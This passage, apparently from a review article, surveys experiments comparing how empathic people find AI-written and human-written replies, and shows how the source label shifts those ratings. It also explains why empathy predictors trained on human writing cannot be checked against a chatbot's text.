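| 3 | crisis-line volunteers | 247 | .83 | .38 |
| 4 | crisis-line volunteers | 58 | not tested | .50 |

The AI replies scored higher every time, and their lead was larger for unhappy accounts than for happy ones. Showing the source cut the lead by more than half in both experiments that compared replies with and without it. In the third experiment, participants chose the AI reply 74% of the time when they didn't know the source and 62% of the time when they did.

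The "expert humans" in the title were five volunteers trained for telephone calls, where much depends on tone of voice and the caller's answers. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that the volunteers' written replies were no better than those of the selected crowd workers. Onlookers judged GPT-4's single messages to strangers better than those written by the volunteers and crowd workers, ten people in all. Nobody in the study was in trouble or received any of the replies, so the ratings measure observed empathy. Ovsyannikova and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not hold for the people being comforted.

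Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, studied how replies affect the people who receive them. Participants described a complicated situation in their own lives and received a reply from either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. To separate the effect of the words from the effect of the label, the researchers told some participants that an AI reply came from a human, and others that a human reply came from an AI. The AI replies made people feel more heard, and the AI label made them feel less heard. When the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and people felt about equally heard by either source.

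### The same words under a different label

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) report nine studies in which 6,282 participants described an emotional experience and received a reply written by a language model. The researchers told some participants that another participant had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and more supportive when they were told a human had written them.

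In the opening study, with 725 participants, Cohen's d (the difference between the two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings) was 0.34. This means that a randomly chosen person who believed the writer was human would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. So the label affects ratings, but the two groups' ratings overlap a great deal.

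Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated this study at Stanford with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among 272 participants, the average rating was 9.15 out of 10 with the human label and 8.46 with the AI label (d = 0.47). With samples of this size, this result and the original study's d of 0.34 are compatible with the same true effect. Both averages are high, so people who were told that a machine had replied still found the reply empathic.

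According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, Rubin and colleagues prompted the model to write replies that stressed either understanding, shared feeling or concern. The human label raised ratings of replies that claimed to share the person's feelings or to care about them, but ratings of the understanding replies were almost the same under both labels. People seem to make the same distinction as Montemayor and colleagues, and accept that a machine may understand them but not that it feels with them.

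As Perry, one of the co-authors, would also expect, the more participants believed that an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply, the less empathic they found it. Zhao's result pointed in the same direction but was too weak to be distinguished from chance. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found a similar pattern with 1,050 people, who rated medical advice as less empathic when it was labelled "AI" (d = 0.27) or "human + AI" (d = 0.26). The label made no difference to how easy they found the advice to understand, so they weren't rating it lower on everything.

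Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked participants to imagine themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. Each time, participants chose between a "HUMAN" and an "AI" deck of cards and received a reply that really came from that source.

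| Study | Participants | Chose human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 57.1% | .89 |
| 2 | 196 | 57.8% | .83 |
| 3 | 195 | 62.1% | .18 |

People preferred the human deck but rated the AI replies higher when they chose them. The AI's lead in ratings nearly disappeared in the third study, which used the stronger human replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments. Undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies in the other two studies, so the size of the lead depends a lot on who writes the human replies. Participants may also have picked the AI deck for situations where they expected it to do well, which would inflate its ratings.

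The study gives mixed support to Perry's theory. As the theory predicts, people went out of their way to hear from a human, though only slightly. But they also rated the AI replies as more effortful, by .78 on a five-point scale in the second study, although they knew that a machine had written them. They probably judged effort by how detailed a reply was. Either the responder's actual effort matters less than Perry thinks, or people consider it only when they choose whom to talk to, and not when they rate a text. Rubin and colleagues' results fit the second explanation, since many participants were willing to wait for a human reply when an AI could answer at once, and some chose to wait just to have a human read their story, without any reply.

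Together, these experiments make a good case that AI writes short messages that people find empathic, but they don't test whether it feels anything. In an interview with the Association for Psychological Science, the Dartmouth psychologist Mark Thornton offered an explanation of the high ratings that doesn't depend on the model feeling anything. A language model learns from countless people consoling one another, and its reply combines their empathy into a kind of average. Averages of many people's guesses are usually better than most single guesses, because individual errors cancel out.

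### What a high score for a chatbot's message means

A predictor trained on people's reactions to news stories can score a chatbot's messages without human raters, but the score doesn't mean what it would for a person's messages.

A model trained on the news-story messages learns to estimate the rating y that goes with a text x:

$$\text{prediction}(x)\approx E[\,y \mid x,\ \text{a person wrote } x \text{ about a news story}\,]$$

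The right-hand side is the average empathy that people reported after writing something like x. If a chatbot's message scores 6, a crowd worker who had written the same words would probably have reported strong compassion. The condition after the bar is false for a chatbot, and the training data doesn't show what should replace it.

An invented example shows why the condition matters. Suppose that half of all human writers feel high empathy, and that 40% of these write "my heart goes out to them", compared with 10% of the others. Then .40/(.40 + .10) = 80% of the people who write the phrase feel high empathy, so it is good evidence of feeling. A chatbot may use the phrase in 95% of its replies to sad stories whatever its internal state, so the phrase can't distinguish one state from another. The predictor still gives the phrase the weight it learned from human writing.

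When a predictor scores human texts, researchers can ask the writers what they felt and correlate their answers with the scores. A chatbot's answers to Batson's scale don't provide the same check, because a model that has learned to write sympathetic messages will also have learned which numbers sympathetic people choose. A match between its message and its ratings shows only that it is consistent. With people, researchers can also compare ratings with conduct, as when Yaden and colleagues found that more compassionate people reported giving more to charity. Whether or not machines have feelings, there is at present no measured state to compare with the score of a chatbot's text, so nobody can say whether a prediction of 6 is accurate or two points too high.

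The difficulty is less severe for other labels. Annotators can rate a chatbot's turns for observed empathy, and users can rate how empathic it seemed, as in SENSE-7 and apparently in most of the test conversations of the 2024 shared task. A model that predicts these labels may still do badly on chatbot text, but researchers can test this by collecting ratings. Some loss of accuracy is to be expected, since Lahnala and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which models trained on two large sets of everyday conversations could not predict empathy in motivational interviewing, even though the training and test conversations were all between people.

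The same reasoning now applies to some human writing, because people can have a chatbot draft a condolence for them. Suppose that 30% of the writers in the example, regardless of how much empathy they feel, let a chatbot write the message, and that the chatbot uses the phrase 95% of the time. The phrase would appear in about 57% of messages from people with high empathy and 36% of the others, and the share of messages containing it that come from people with high empathy would drop from 80% to 61%. A predictor trained on the older messages would still estimate an 80% chance of high empathy for messages with the phrase.
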